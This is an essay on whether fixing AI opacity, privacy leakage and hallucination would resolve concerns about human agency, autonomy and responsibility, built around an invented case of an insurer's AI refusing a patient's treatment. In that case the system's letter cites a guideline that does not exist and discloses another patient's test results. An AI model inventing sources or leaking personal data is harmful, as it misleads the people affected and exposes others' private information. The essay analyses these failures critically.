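# Whether Solving AI's Technical Failures Resolves the Ethical Concerns They Raise

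## The three failures, the ethical concerns, and what it means to resolve one

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help decide who gets a loan, how long a convicted person spends in prison and which medical treatments an insurer pays for. Three technical failures recur in these systems. People often cannot tell why a system produced its output, a system may disclose personal information, and it may present false statements as fact. Engineers try to reduce these failures, which also raise ethical concerns about human agency, autonomy and responsibility. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether fixing the failures would resolve those concerns.

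### Language models and their failures

Many of the systems in question are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and act on requests. A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes, so the model learns patterns from examples instead of having them written in by hand. When given text such as a question, a medical record or a set of instructions, the model produces a reply piece by piece, according to probabilities that the network computes. An organisation can use the same model to answer customers, summarise files or recommend decisions.

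A system is opaque when people cannot tell why it gave one output and not another. The person affected may simply not have been told why. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* points out that with neural networks, even the programmers often do not know which patterns in the data the system has used.

Privacy leakage happens when an AI system discloses personal information from its training data or from material someone gave it. A model can leak by reproducing a passage of its training text, or by passing on the contents of a file it received for a different task.

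A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls hallucinations "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". Tone does little to help readers spot one. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how models word their answers, found no hedging in 75.3% of the wrong answers.

### Agency, autonomy and responsibility

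Agency is a person's capacity to act on their own reasons and to affect what happens. Philosophers usually require a lot of a moral agent. On the "thick" account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such an agent knows something about the world, can act in it, can act on reasons (including preferences it has reflected on) and can feel suffering or joy. Computer scientists often use "agent" in a thinner sense, for anything that does something, so a program that books flights can be called an "AI agent". The ethical concerns are about the human capacity. A patient exercises it when she appeals against a decision to refuse her treatment, and she loses some of it if nothing she could write in the appeal would change that decision.

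Autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their own life by beliefs and values that are their own. It can come apart from agency. Someone whom an app has steered into wanting whatever its owner sells may be very effective at getting it, and still not be running her own life. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, a survey on the website of the European human rights organisation, locates the wrong in such cases in whose interests the steering serves: a system disrespects a person's autonomy when the choice it favours puts a third party's interests above hers. Autonomy also depends on information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as the ability to make informed choices and act on them, and a person who plans around a hallucinated fact has not made an informed choice, even if nobody meant to mislead her. (Engineers call a machine "autonomous" when it runs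 with little human control. That is a matter of degree and implies nothing about values.)

"Responsible" is the most ambiguous of these words, because it can mean causing a harm, being to blame for it, or having to answer for it. A storm that takes off a roof is responsible only in the first sense. Being to blame means deserving criticism, which the Council of Europe text ties to having some control over the action and intending it. Having to answer for a harm means owing other people an account of it, and often a remedy. A company may have to answer for an employee's mistake even if it trained her well and nobody in management did anything wrong.

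Better tools for studying an AI system may well help investigators find the cause of a harm, but they do not by themselves give anyone more control over the system. Who must answer to whom for the harm depends on laws, contracts and roles. Some philosophers think that AI creates a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm caused through an AI system. The idea became prominent in arguments about autonomous weapons, where blaming either the commander or the machine seemed inappropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists sceptics, and leaves open whether AI disrupts how people assign responsibility or has only caused temporary confusion.

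### The insurer case

A patient needs an expensive treatment. Her doctor asks her insurer to agree in advance to pay for it, a step that American insurers call prior authorization. The insurer gives the request, her medical record and her policy terms to an AI system built on a language model. The system writes a refusal letter, and the insurer sends it. When she asks why she was refused, nobody at the company can tell her. The letter includes another patient's test results. It also cites a clinical guideline to support the refusal, but her doctor finds that the guideline does not exist.

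The case is invented, but its setting is ordinary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from an American health policy organisation, cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 US states. Of those that responded, 84% used AI or machine learning, for tasks that included prior authorization. Patients have brought class actions over algorithms that insurers used in denying claims, arguing that nobody assessed them individually and that the insurers disclosed too little about the algorithms and the data behind them. As of May 2026, the courts had not resolved these cases.

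The US government is trying the practice too. In six states, it has contracted with AI companies to run prior authorization for certain services under Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Federal officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape. Such complaints are hard to attribute to any one technical failure, because a badly run office can produce errors and delays without AI.

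The invented case separates the different kinds of responsibility. The system's output caused the refusal. An employee who signed the letter without reading it may be to blame, and so may a developer who knew that the system made up citations and said nothing. The insurer has to answer to the patient whether or not anyone is to blame, because it promised her cover.

### The "suppose it were fixed" test

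Now suppose all three faults are gone and the refusal is correct. The insurer can explain, in terms the patient can follow, which considerations actually produced the decision. Nobody else's record appears in the letter, and the guideline is real and supports the refusal. "Correct" here means careful, well-informed human reviewers applying the same policy to the same record would also have refused, whether or not the policy is fair. Does the patient still have a complaint?

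Philosophers use suppositions like this to find out what an objection rests on. One of Susienka's (2026) examples in *Bearing the Moral Weight* is an AI's refusal of coverage for a life-saving treatment. She holds that the threat to human dignity "would remain even if human experts were to agree" with the AI. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, a paper on AI judges, raises an objection that is supposed to hold even if an AI judge's decisions were indistinguishable from a human's. Susienka objects that no person takes the decision on as their own, while the paper on judges objects that statistical correlations cannot supply the right rationale, even when they lead to the right outcome. Someone could accept either objection and reject the other, so it is not enough to say that "the ethical problem" survives the fix without specifying which problem.

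Applied to one concern at a time, the test can give three results.

Fixing a technical failure may make the ethical concern disappear. The patient's doctor lost a week looking for a guideline that did not exist, and once every citation is real, nobody will have that complaint. Fixing the failure that let strangers read the other patient's test results would likewise remove her complaint.

Stopping leaks removes part of the privacy concern, but an insurer whose system never exposes a record still collects records, and patients may object to how it uses them. KFF warns that the data sharing meant to speed up prior authorization could also lead to uses that the sharing agreements do not allow, such as commercial sale or training new AI tools.

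A remaining concern is one that would still stand if the technical failure were gone. If the patient's complaint is that no human considered her case before refusing her, none of the three repairs resolves it, because none of them has a human consider her case.

It is easy to read too much into this last result. A remaining concern may be minor, and a patient might reasonably accept it in exchange for a quicker or more accurate decision. Also, people who try to imagine a flawless system may still picture the flawed ones they have encountered, and then report their distrust of the machine as a remaining concern.

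Another test is whether the same complaint would arise without AI. The US Department of Labor brought a case against a large claims administrator, alleging that it had denied claims automatically and in bulk, without judging medical necessity in each one. According to KFF, the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. Those patients could make the same complaint as the patient in the invented case, that nobody looked. If a clerk with a checklist would raise the same concern, the concern is about how institutions treat people, and AI matters because it makes such treatment cheaper and more common. Some lawmakers have addressed that treatment directly. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse treatment on grounds of medical necessity and bars insurers from leaving the decision to an automated process alone, so an insurer cannot comply by improving its software.

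### Perfect fixes and available fixes

The test supposes a perfect fix, but the fixes an insurer can actually install are imperfect. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Systems have improved since and will keep improving, but for some failures a perfect fix may be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the view that some opacity cannot be removed even in principle. In other cases a perfect fix is easy but useless. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model makes no errors if it answers "I don't know" to every question, but no insurer could process a claim with such a model.

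An argument that holds for a perfect fix may fail for an available one. One example is the claim that the patient has no complaint because the refusal was correct, since a real system's refusals are correct only most of the time. If an insurer decides a million requests a year and its system errs once in a thousand, a thousand people get a wrong decision, and a patient who is refused cannot tell from the letter whether she is one of them. She therefore has reason to want an explanation and an appeal, which a guarantee of correctness might have made pointless.

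Critics who grant for the sake of argument that an AI system is perfect are making a shrewd concession, because a concern that survives merely because no person made the decision also applies to a flawed system that leaves people out in the same way. We can't draw a similar conclusion about concerns that perfection would remove, since these may not fade steadily as systems improve. The obvious candidate is over-reliance, which is following an AI system's output when it is wrong and could have been seen to be wrong. Staff who find a mistake in every third letter will read every letter. If only one letter in a thousand has a mistake, they may stop reading and send out the remaining mistakes unchecked. With a flawless system, there would be no mistakes to miss. The danger could therefore be greatest when the system is very good but not yet perfect, and successful engineering would be expected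 to keep it in that state for some time.

### Four views

People who have thought about cases like the insurer's fall roughly into four camps, and some belong to more than one. The first holds that a procedure needs no further justification if it reaches the right result often enough. The second holds that the people affected by some decisions are owed a human decision-maker, however accurate the machine is. The third holds that technical fixes contain ethical choices, since someone must decide which errors to tolerate and whose information to protect before an engineer can call a system fixed. The fourth predicts that more reliable AI will weaken human agency, because people who seldom have to check results or make decisions lose the ability to do either.

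## The view that reliable performance is enough

In the mid-1960s the American physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the phrase "technological fix" for using engineering to solve a social problem while leaving people's behaviour much as it was. For example, a region short of water can build a desalination plant instead of spending years persuading people to use less. Weinberg admitted that such fixes leave deeper causes alone and can create new problems, but he defended them because changing people's habits is slow and often fails. Most people who use the phrase now mean it as a criticism, but some philosophers make a similar case about opaque AI. They argue that people distrust a system they cannot understand mainly because it might be wrong, so showing that it is right often enough removes most of the reason for distrust.

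### Medicine without explanations

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. He traces the demand that AI systems be explainable to a very old idea that experts know the causes at work in their field and can use them to justify their advice. Structural engineers fit this idea well because they know nearly all the causes that matter, so they can explain why a bridge will stand and which parts of the design could change.

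Doctors often cannot explain why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They have also relied on theories that turned out to be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. London concludes that in a field where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, a careful test of whether something works should count for more than an account of why it works.

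He adds that doctors' own judgments are opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for someone older or sicker than the patients in the trials relies on associations from her experience, which nobody else can inspect. Equally qualified colleagues might decide differently. If we accept opaque judgments from her, it seems unfair to reject a machine for the same fault.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, makes the same complaint about science. In his example, a neuroradiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and supports the diagnosis by pointing to the plaques on the scan, her training on thousands of other scans and her record of accuracy. Her colleagues would normally accept this, even though it doesn't prove that only the plaques influenced her. An AI system's developers could similarly offer an image highlighting the regions the system relied on, details of its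 training and its record of accuracy. Demanding a full account of the system's inner workings as well would hold machines to a higher standard than people.

This is a good argument against demanding complete transparency, but it does not show that accuracy is enough, and Peters does not think it is. He also wants experts to check and monitor the system, and explanations that are reasonably faithful to what it does. A blind spot in a model used in a thousand hospitals affects patients in all of them, rather than just one radiologist's patients, which is a reason to test the model more rigorously than anyone tests a radiologist.

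Critics of London's position often cite a pneumonia study by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and change it.

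London draws a different lesson. The network was right about who dies under normal care, and the mistake would be to use it to predict who would die without that care. Hospitals should therefore test a system on the exact decision it will inform, in real clinics and against current practice, and use it for nothing else. This rule is sensible, but patients can be harmed before it reveals a fault of this kind. More checks against old hospital records would not reveal the fault, because the network's predictions match those records. A trial would reveal it when patients with asthma got worse at home, whereas someone who could read the model might have noticed it before any patient was involved.

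### What an explanation costs

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", and a numerical example shows why. Suppose 10,000 patients are tested for a disease that 1,000 of them have. A hospital can buy an explainable system that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly or an opaque one that diagnoses 95% correctly. Each system's accuracy is the same for sick and healthy patients.

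| System | Missed diagnoses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable, 90% accurate | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Opaque, 95% accurate | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Calls everyone healthy, 90% accurate | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A hospital that insists on the explainable system misses 50 more sick patients and gives 450 more healthy people a false alarm. Those 50 patients could reasonably object that the explanation did not help them. But a single accuracy figure does not distinguish missed illnesses from false alarms. The useless system in the last row, which calls everyone healthy, is also right 90% of the time. The hospital therefore needs to know which errors it would avoid before it gives up an explanation for five percentage points of accuracy.

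The explanation might also make up for the explainable system's lower accuracy. If doctors used it to catch half of that system's errors, caught none of the opaque system's and added none of their own, both systems would leave the same number of errors. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) argues that an accurate but opaque system can even make the final decisions worse, because people are bad at judging when to rely on it. Doctors may also refuse to use a system they cannot understand. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2024) argues that this possibility alone gives designers a reason to favour interpretable systems, since a system has no benefit if doctors ignore it.

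The hospital may often be able to have both accuracy and an explanation, though all this assumes that it has to choose. Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, calls it "a myth" that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She advises using models that people can understand from the start. Buijsman cites four papers that did not find a clear inverse relation between accuracy and interpretability.

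The accuracy advantage of opaque systems seems to depend heavily on the type of data. Theodoros Evgeniou, who has studied explanations of medical AI, told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that opaque systems were by far the most accurate for medical images. According to the same article, early research had found little difference on less complex data. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) favour simple models where developers can build them, but note that this is hard for text and images, and that in some cases an equally good simple model may not exist.

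An insurer that scores claims on twenty numerical fields might therefore find a simple model that performs as well as an opaque one, in which case London's argument would give it no reason to buy the opaque one. An insurer whose system reads doctors' letters probably has no such alternative, so the argument that giving up the opaque model would reduce performance still applies.

### What counts as reliable

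A high score on one test is weak evidence that a system is reliable. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) describe what better evidence would be. They begin with a problem for tools that explain opaque systems. Suppose one program classifies a mole as cancerous and a second produces a heat map of the features that supposedly led to that result. To trust the map, a doctor needs some reason to think it shows what the first program really did. If the second program is also opaque, she can't get that reason by looking at how it works.

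Computational reliabilism adapts an older theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, medical staff who use a system to calculate chemotherapy doses are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable, even if none of them can follow its calculations.

Durán and Jongsma take over four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

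- Developers have compared the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They have checked whether the results reflect the thing they are modelling or are a product of how they built the model.
- The methods have a record of success, and the developers have learned from past failures.
- Experts in the field have judged the system and its results.

They add transparency as a further sign, and deny only that it is enough by itself.

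A program said to recognise criminals by their faces shows why the experts matter. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no criminal convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result did not come just from fitting arbitrary labels.

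Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that the network was still unreliable. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects these with the distance between a person's eyes. Even if the network sorted the photographs correctly, that did not justify believing that a stranger was a criminal because of his face. Durán compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they moved. He also doubts that the network would have done as well on a larger, more varied set of photographs.

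This answer protects computational reliabilism from an embarrassing example, but it makes reliability much harder to establish. Someone has to decide whether criminality is something a photograph could reveal, and a better score would not settle that. A system can also be reliable in one place but not another. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment, which had a strong though partly exaggerated reputation in the United States. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its results matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses.

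Durán and Jongsma also think that people blame opacity for problems with other causes. Doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they cannot fully explain. A patient who cares more about avoiding pain than living longer has reason to fear a system that ranks treatments by the years of life they add. But the threat to her autonomy comes from having no choice, and her doctor could offer her a choice even if nobody understood how the system ranked the treatments.

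### What people want explanations for

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) examines the reasons people give for wanting explanations and asks whether those reasons could be satisfied in other ways. She thinks that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She also thinks that people usually want it as a means to another end, and that treating its absence as the problem then makes them overlook other solutions.

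One such aim is justification. People who use a system need grounds for accepting its output. Krishnan's answer, similar to Durán and Jongsma's, is that a sufficiently reliable process provides those grounds.

Another reason for wanting interpretable systems is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan replies that investigators can find out whether a system treats some groups unfairly by comparing its results across groups, without looking inside it. If an insurer's system refuses 30% of claims from one group and 10% from another with the same medical needs, something is wrong, whatever is happening inside. Engineers also have ways to reduce such differences without making the system interpretable.

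This is a strong reply for a regulator, and comparing results may work better than reading explanations one at a time. It is much weaker for a patient who has only her own refusal letter. She does not have the other claims, and even if she knew of a pattern across thousands of people, she could not tell from it whether her own refusal was part of it.

### Justice as being right often enough

Buijsman suggests that one idea of justice lies behind all these arguments, although it is not explicit in any of them. The philosopher John Rawls called it imperfect procedural justice, and his standard example is the criminal trial. The right result is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no procedure can guarantee it. On Buijsman's reading, a trial procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough. An individual verdict is then justified if the court followed the procedure,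 even if the verdict is mistaken, and higher courts exist partly to check that the procedure was followed.

Suppose an insurer's clerks wrongly refuse one valid claim in fifty and a well-tested AI system wrongly refuses one in a thousand. For every 100,000 valid claims, the clerks would wrongly refuse 2,000 and the system 100. On this view, an insurer that kept the clerks because they could talk about their reasons would need a very good justification for choosing 1,900 additional wrongful refusals.

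Trials are an imperfect model for the argument, though, because many courts exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, even when it is true and would help convict a guilty person. People evidently want things from a trial besides correct verdicts, and they may want the same things from an insurer.

### Justified without being explained

A system's defenders can also drop the demand for an explanation and offer a different kind of reason. Babic and colleagues rely on a distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the action whether or not it moved anyone.

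They illustrate the difference with a man called John, who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it and tell him the result. This reason explains his donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

Normative reasons, which justify a decision, often matter more in law than the reasons that motivated it. An American appeal judge normally reviews the trial judge's stated reasons for legal errors. She does not investigate what really moved him, even if she suspects that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor. Babic and colleagues want people to treat AI decisions similarly.

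Suppose a hospital uses an opaque system to rank patients for kidney transplants, and a patient called Tom wants to know why he ranks so low. The hospital could use a tool that builds a simple approximation of how the system treats patients like him. But Babic and Cohen (2024) had already argued that current methods of this kind often cannot reveal the real reasons for a decision or support judgments of blame. On the newer argument, Tom needs a moral case for his rank. It might compare his need and his chance of a successful transplant with those of other patients, and show that his race played no part.

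Understanding how a system works does not always make people trust it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that disadvantages people who drive red sports cars. Everyone could understand this system, and understanding it would make them trust it less. People do trust paracetamol, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works, because it has been tested in clinical trials and a drug regulator oversees it. The comparison supports trusting an AI system only if someone has tested that system with similar care.

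It is risky to judge decisions by reasons that someone found afterwards. Suppose the insurer's system refuses a patient's claim because of her postcode, but her medical record happens to justify a refusal too, so the insurer can give her good reasons. If a neighbour with a strong claim then gets the same refusal, an employee whose job is to defend the company's decisions will be tempted to find reasons for that one as well.

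Babic and colleagues accept that an appeal judge should care if the trial judge took a bribe. But a bribe matters because it is a motivating reason, so hidden motives must sometimes matter. The defenders' best reply is Krishnan's comparison of results across groups, which could reveal the postcode pattern without anyone looking inside the system.

### Where there is no agreed right answer

Calling a system accurate means comparing its results with right answers that someone can establish independently. A biopsy can show whether a tumour is malignant, but there is no similar test for whether Tom should be fifty-seventh in the queue for a kidney, because people disagree about how to weigh urgency against the years of life a transplant would add. Rawls's example of a criminal trial does not help here, because it assumes there is a fact about who is guilty, which the court may get wrong.

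Durán and Jongsma give an example in which a correct prediction does not settle what to do. An algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups are putting safety first, and a more accurate prediction would not determine how much risk of overtreatment they should accept.

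Defenders of the view can narrow it to say that reliability justifies believing a prediction but leaves the decision to people. Durán and Jongsma take this position, and want medical systems to present several suitable treatments with their risks so that the patient can choose by her own values. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), reaches the compatible conclusion that there is a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all unexplainable medical AI. The narrower view works in a clinic where a doctor discusses the result with the patient. It is less help when an insurer has bought a system to avoid such discussions.

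A better response is that human decision-makers have no list of right answers either. Nobody can give a transplant committee an accuracy score, but we can still tell good committees from bad ones by asking whether they considered the right things and can defend the results. Babic and colleagues would ask the same about an AI system. They allow that there may be several acceptable ways to justify a decision, which may appeal to the process, the pattern of outcomes or both. For instance, a lottery might be a fair way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, but they think it would ordinarily be the wrong way to allocate organs.

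I would count this as the strongest form of the view, but it no longer relies on performance alone.

Babic and colleagues do not think the moral reasoning should be automated, so people still have to decide which considerations count and defend the results to those affected.

Other concerns arise even when the answer is not disputed. Researchers at Stanford University built a system to predict which patients would die within three to twelve months, so that hospitals could offer them palliative care. Babic and colleagues point out that explaining such a prediction to a patient would not make it less disruptive to her life. Making it more accurate would not make it less disruptive either, and someone would still have to decide whether to tell her.

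The patient whose insurer refused her treatment is in a similar position if her policy covers only "medically necessary" care, because deciding what is necessary partly means judging how much benefit is worth paying for. The insurer could meet Babic and colleagues' standard by having an employee defend that judgment to her. Susienka would still object, because the employee would be defending a decision that no person had made.

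## The view that some decisions are owed by a person

Susienka's objection to the insurer's refusal is about what people give each other by making such decisions themselves. She is willing to assume that the system decides correctly and that engineers have made progress on bias, explanation and accountability, so her objection does not depend on any technical fault.

### What the decision-maker owes

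Susienka starts from a distinction that the American philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977 between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements, so people can deserve more or less of it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. Everyone is equally entitled to it, so a judge owes it even to a defendant he rightly despises.

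Some jobs add further duties. A doctor has duties of care to her patients, and a judge has duties of justice to the defendant. Susienka focuses on these relationships and mostly sets aside weapons and self-driving cars. A judge has time to think about a sentence, but events involving weapons and self-driving cars often move too fast for a person to take over.

She argues that people in these roles must "bear the moral weight" of their decisions. A judge does this by making a judgment his own and applying it to a particular defendant, knowing what it will do to the defendant's life. An AI system can propose a sentence, but on her account somebody still has to take responsibility for imposing it. She expects this to be emotionally demanding, and would worry about a judge who felt nothing. If the judge merely reports the system's conclusion, nobody bears the weight and the defendant does not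 get recognition respect.

A defendant is vulnerable to the person who sentences him, and Susienka thinks he needs that person to see him as a human being of equal worth. She argues that an unbiased AI judge would treat all defendants alike but would not show them equal respect, because no one would recognise them as equals.

A person's failure to make a decision they owed differs from a responsibility gap, because the machine's decision may be correct and everyone knows whose job it was to decide. A law making hospitals pay for every mistake their systems made would help patients harmed by those mistakes, but not a patient whose doctor had left a correct decision to the machine.

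The insurer case resembles one of Susienka's own examples, but it fits this argument less well than the courtroom does. The employee who handles the claim has probably never met the patient, and the patient's own doctor has a duty of care but no power to approve the payment. The insurer promised to pay for necessary treatment, but that is not obviously a promise that somebody will feel the weight of refusing it. Susienka also appeals to citizens' duties to one another, but these are vaguer than a judge's duties and do not establish which employee owes the patient what.

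### When the person does not care

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people reliably treat each other with more dignity than machines do. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes officials in courts and welfare offices who have to rank large numbers of people quickly. An applicant must let a powerful stranger examine her failings, and the stranger may dislike her. Huq thinks she might keep more of her dignity with an impersonal machine. He mentions Woebot, an automated therapy program that users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

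Susienka can agree that the hurried official also fails the applicant. But then her argument gives applicants no reason to prefer an indifferent official to an accurate machine, since neither recognises them. It does give institutions a reason to hire people who take these decisions seriously and to allow them enough time. Susienka fears that adopting AI means giving up on that effort.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also criticise the argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They say that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. That may well be true when a good official decides, but an institution with no plans to train or keep good officials can hardly use this point to defend the bad ones it has.

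### Endorsing what the machine suggests

Suppose the insurer's system drafts a refusal, and a doctor on the insurer's staff reads the patient's record, considers what the refusal will mean for the patient, agrees with it and signs. The doctor seems to have done everything Susienka asks, since she has made the judgment her own. It should not matter that a machine suggested it first, because judges adopt arguments from lawyers and doctors follow guidelines that other people wrote.

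Susienka doubts that this arrangement would protect patients, but her reasons are practical. She expects reviewers to overrule the system rarely because they are under pressure to agree with it. She also thinks the arrangement puts more distance between the decision-maker and the patient. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that reviewers may become "moral crumple zones", people whose main function is to take the blame for a system they only partly control.

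These worries concern reviewers who don't really decide. A reviewer who reads carefully and would refuse to sign if she disagreed could still agree every time and give patients what Susienka thinks they are owed. On this reading, the view allows extensive use of AI, and the main drawback is the time reviewers must spend.

That cost depends on which decisions need a reviewer. If an insurer handles a million requests a year and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 167,000 hours, which is a year's work for roughly a hundred full-time staff. If the system recommends refusing one request in ten and reviewers see only those, about ten people could do the work. Susienka's argument applies most naturally to the refusals, because a patient whose treatment is approved is unlikely to complain that no one appreciated what was at stake.

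### What the decision-maker loses

Susienka also thinks that people who hand over grave decisions diminish their own dignity. She borrows the idea of "effective responsibility" from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies start to break down when people feel shut out and believe their contribution makes no difference. She fears a similar detachment if AI systems use citizens' data to work out what they want and then act on their behalf.

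Her most persuasive example is the law. She cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether people should obey it. A judge who must imprison a man for life under a harsh statute may come to think the statute is wrong. An AI judge could impose the same sentences without anyone having to confront what the statute does. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, likewise worries that AI in the courts would interfere with the law's role in helping people see one another as beings who matter.

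This part of the argument relies on a prediction about what people will do once they stop making these decisions, including whether they will keep the skill to make them, and that prediction could be wrong. Human judges have applied harsh statutes for decades without objecting, and people might notice a bad law sooner from a public record of an AI judge's sentences than from human judges' scattered rulings.

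There is also a limit to what the decision-maker's interests can justify. Making the decision may be good for a human reviewer's moral capacities, but that is a weak justification to give a patient who is wrongly refused treatment. If the machine is much more accurate, Susienka's case has to rest mainly on what the patient would lose if it decided.

### Acting for the right reasons

Susienka draws some support from the debate about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that machines cannot exercise moral judgment because it cannot be reduced to rules. Their argument was more persuasive when people pictured AI as a program following written rules. Language models learn from examples, so they might learn to make good moral decisions even if morality cannot be reduced to rules.

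In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that even if autonomous weapons made decisions as good as a human's, deploying them would be wrong because machines cannot act for the right reasons. They compare the machine with a soldier who is a sociopath, unmoved by the moral reasons for sparing one person and killing another. Even if he shot only legitimate targets, an army would have reason not to send him. They accept that this reason could be outweighed if the machines made far fewer moral mistakes than human soldiers.

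This conflicts with Babic and colleagues' view that good reasons can justify a decision even if those reasons did not motivate it. People seem to agree with them about ordinary services. An employee who approves a valid claim only because she wants her salary has not wronged the patient. Motives plausibly matter more in killing than in handling claims, and they may matter more in sentencing too.

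The argument is contested even for weapons. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* rejects it. Purves and Jenkins, two of its original proponents, have since acknowledged in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker, that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter so much whether a machine or a human kills a soldier.

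Susienka also cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wrote in 2021 that "Ethics is personal in a way that science is not". He thinks the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. A mathematical proof is equally good whoever presents it. But if someone tells a dying patient that it is time to stop treatment, it may matter to her whether the speaker has ever lost anyone. This helps explain why she would want a person to tell her, but it doesn't show that the same person must have made the decision.

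### Whether an AI could bear the weight

Susienka's argument assumes that AI systems are not moral agents. She accepts that they can pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but says they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the bodily vulnerability that people share. AI systems may not always lack these traits, and some of the traits may not matter for moral agency.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a being could be a moral agent without having any experiences. Semler considers four capacities that moral agency requires: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding those reasons. On Semler's account, none of these depends on feeling anything.

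Semler imagines a being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing, and that has harmed someone. It knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and may offer compensation. Semler sees no clear reason why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. People also understand moral facts about experiences they have never had. For example, a man can understand the significance of how a workplace treats women. But that man has had some experiences, and Semler concedes that the case for a being with none is partly speculative.

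Even if Semler is right, Susienka could still say that an AI is outside the relationships that create these duties. Semler allows for this objection because it is about relationships rather than moral agency. But people often enter such relationships just by taking a job. A newly appointed judge, for example, has duties to a defendant she met this morning. If an AI could really take on those duties, Susienka would need to explain why only a human should have the role.

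Shared vulnerability is the best candidate for what a human decision-maker has and an AI lacks. A judge, like the defendant, can fall ill, lose a child or go to prison. Improving AI might make it more urgent to ask whether recognition has to come from someone whose life could go wrong in these ways, but it could not settle the question.

### Choosing the more accurate machine

A patient might understand all this and still prefer the machine because it makes fewer mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas accepts this preference as reasonable in some cases, and he compares diagnosing cancer with sentencing criminals. In diagnosis, accuracy may be all-important, and it hardly matters whether a doctor or a machine provides it. In sentencing, he thinks something valuable would be lost with a robot judge, even if its sentences were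 less biased, because citizens who live under the same law owe each other a kind of reciprocity that a machine has no part in.

An insurer deciding whether to cover a treatment must estimate whether it is likely to work. This is like diagnosis, and the patient has every reason to want the most accurate answer. The insurer must also decide whether the likely benefit is worth paying for, which is closer to sentencing because it concerns what members of a group can fairly claim from one another.

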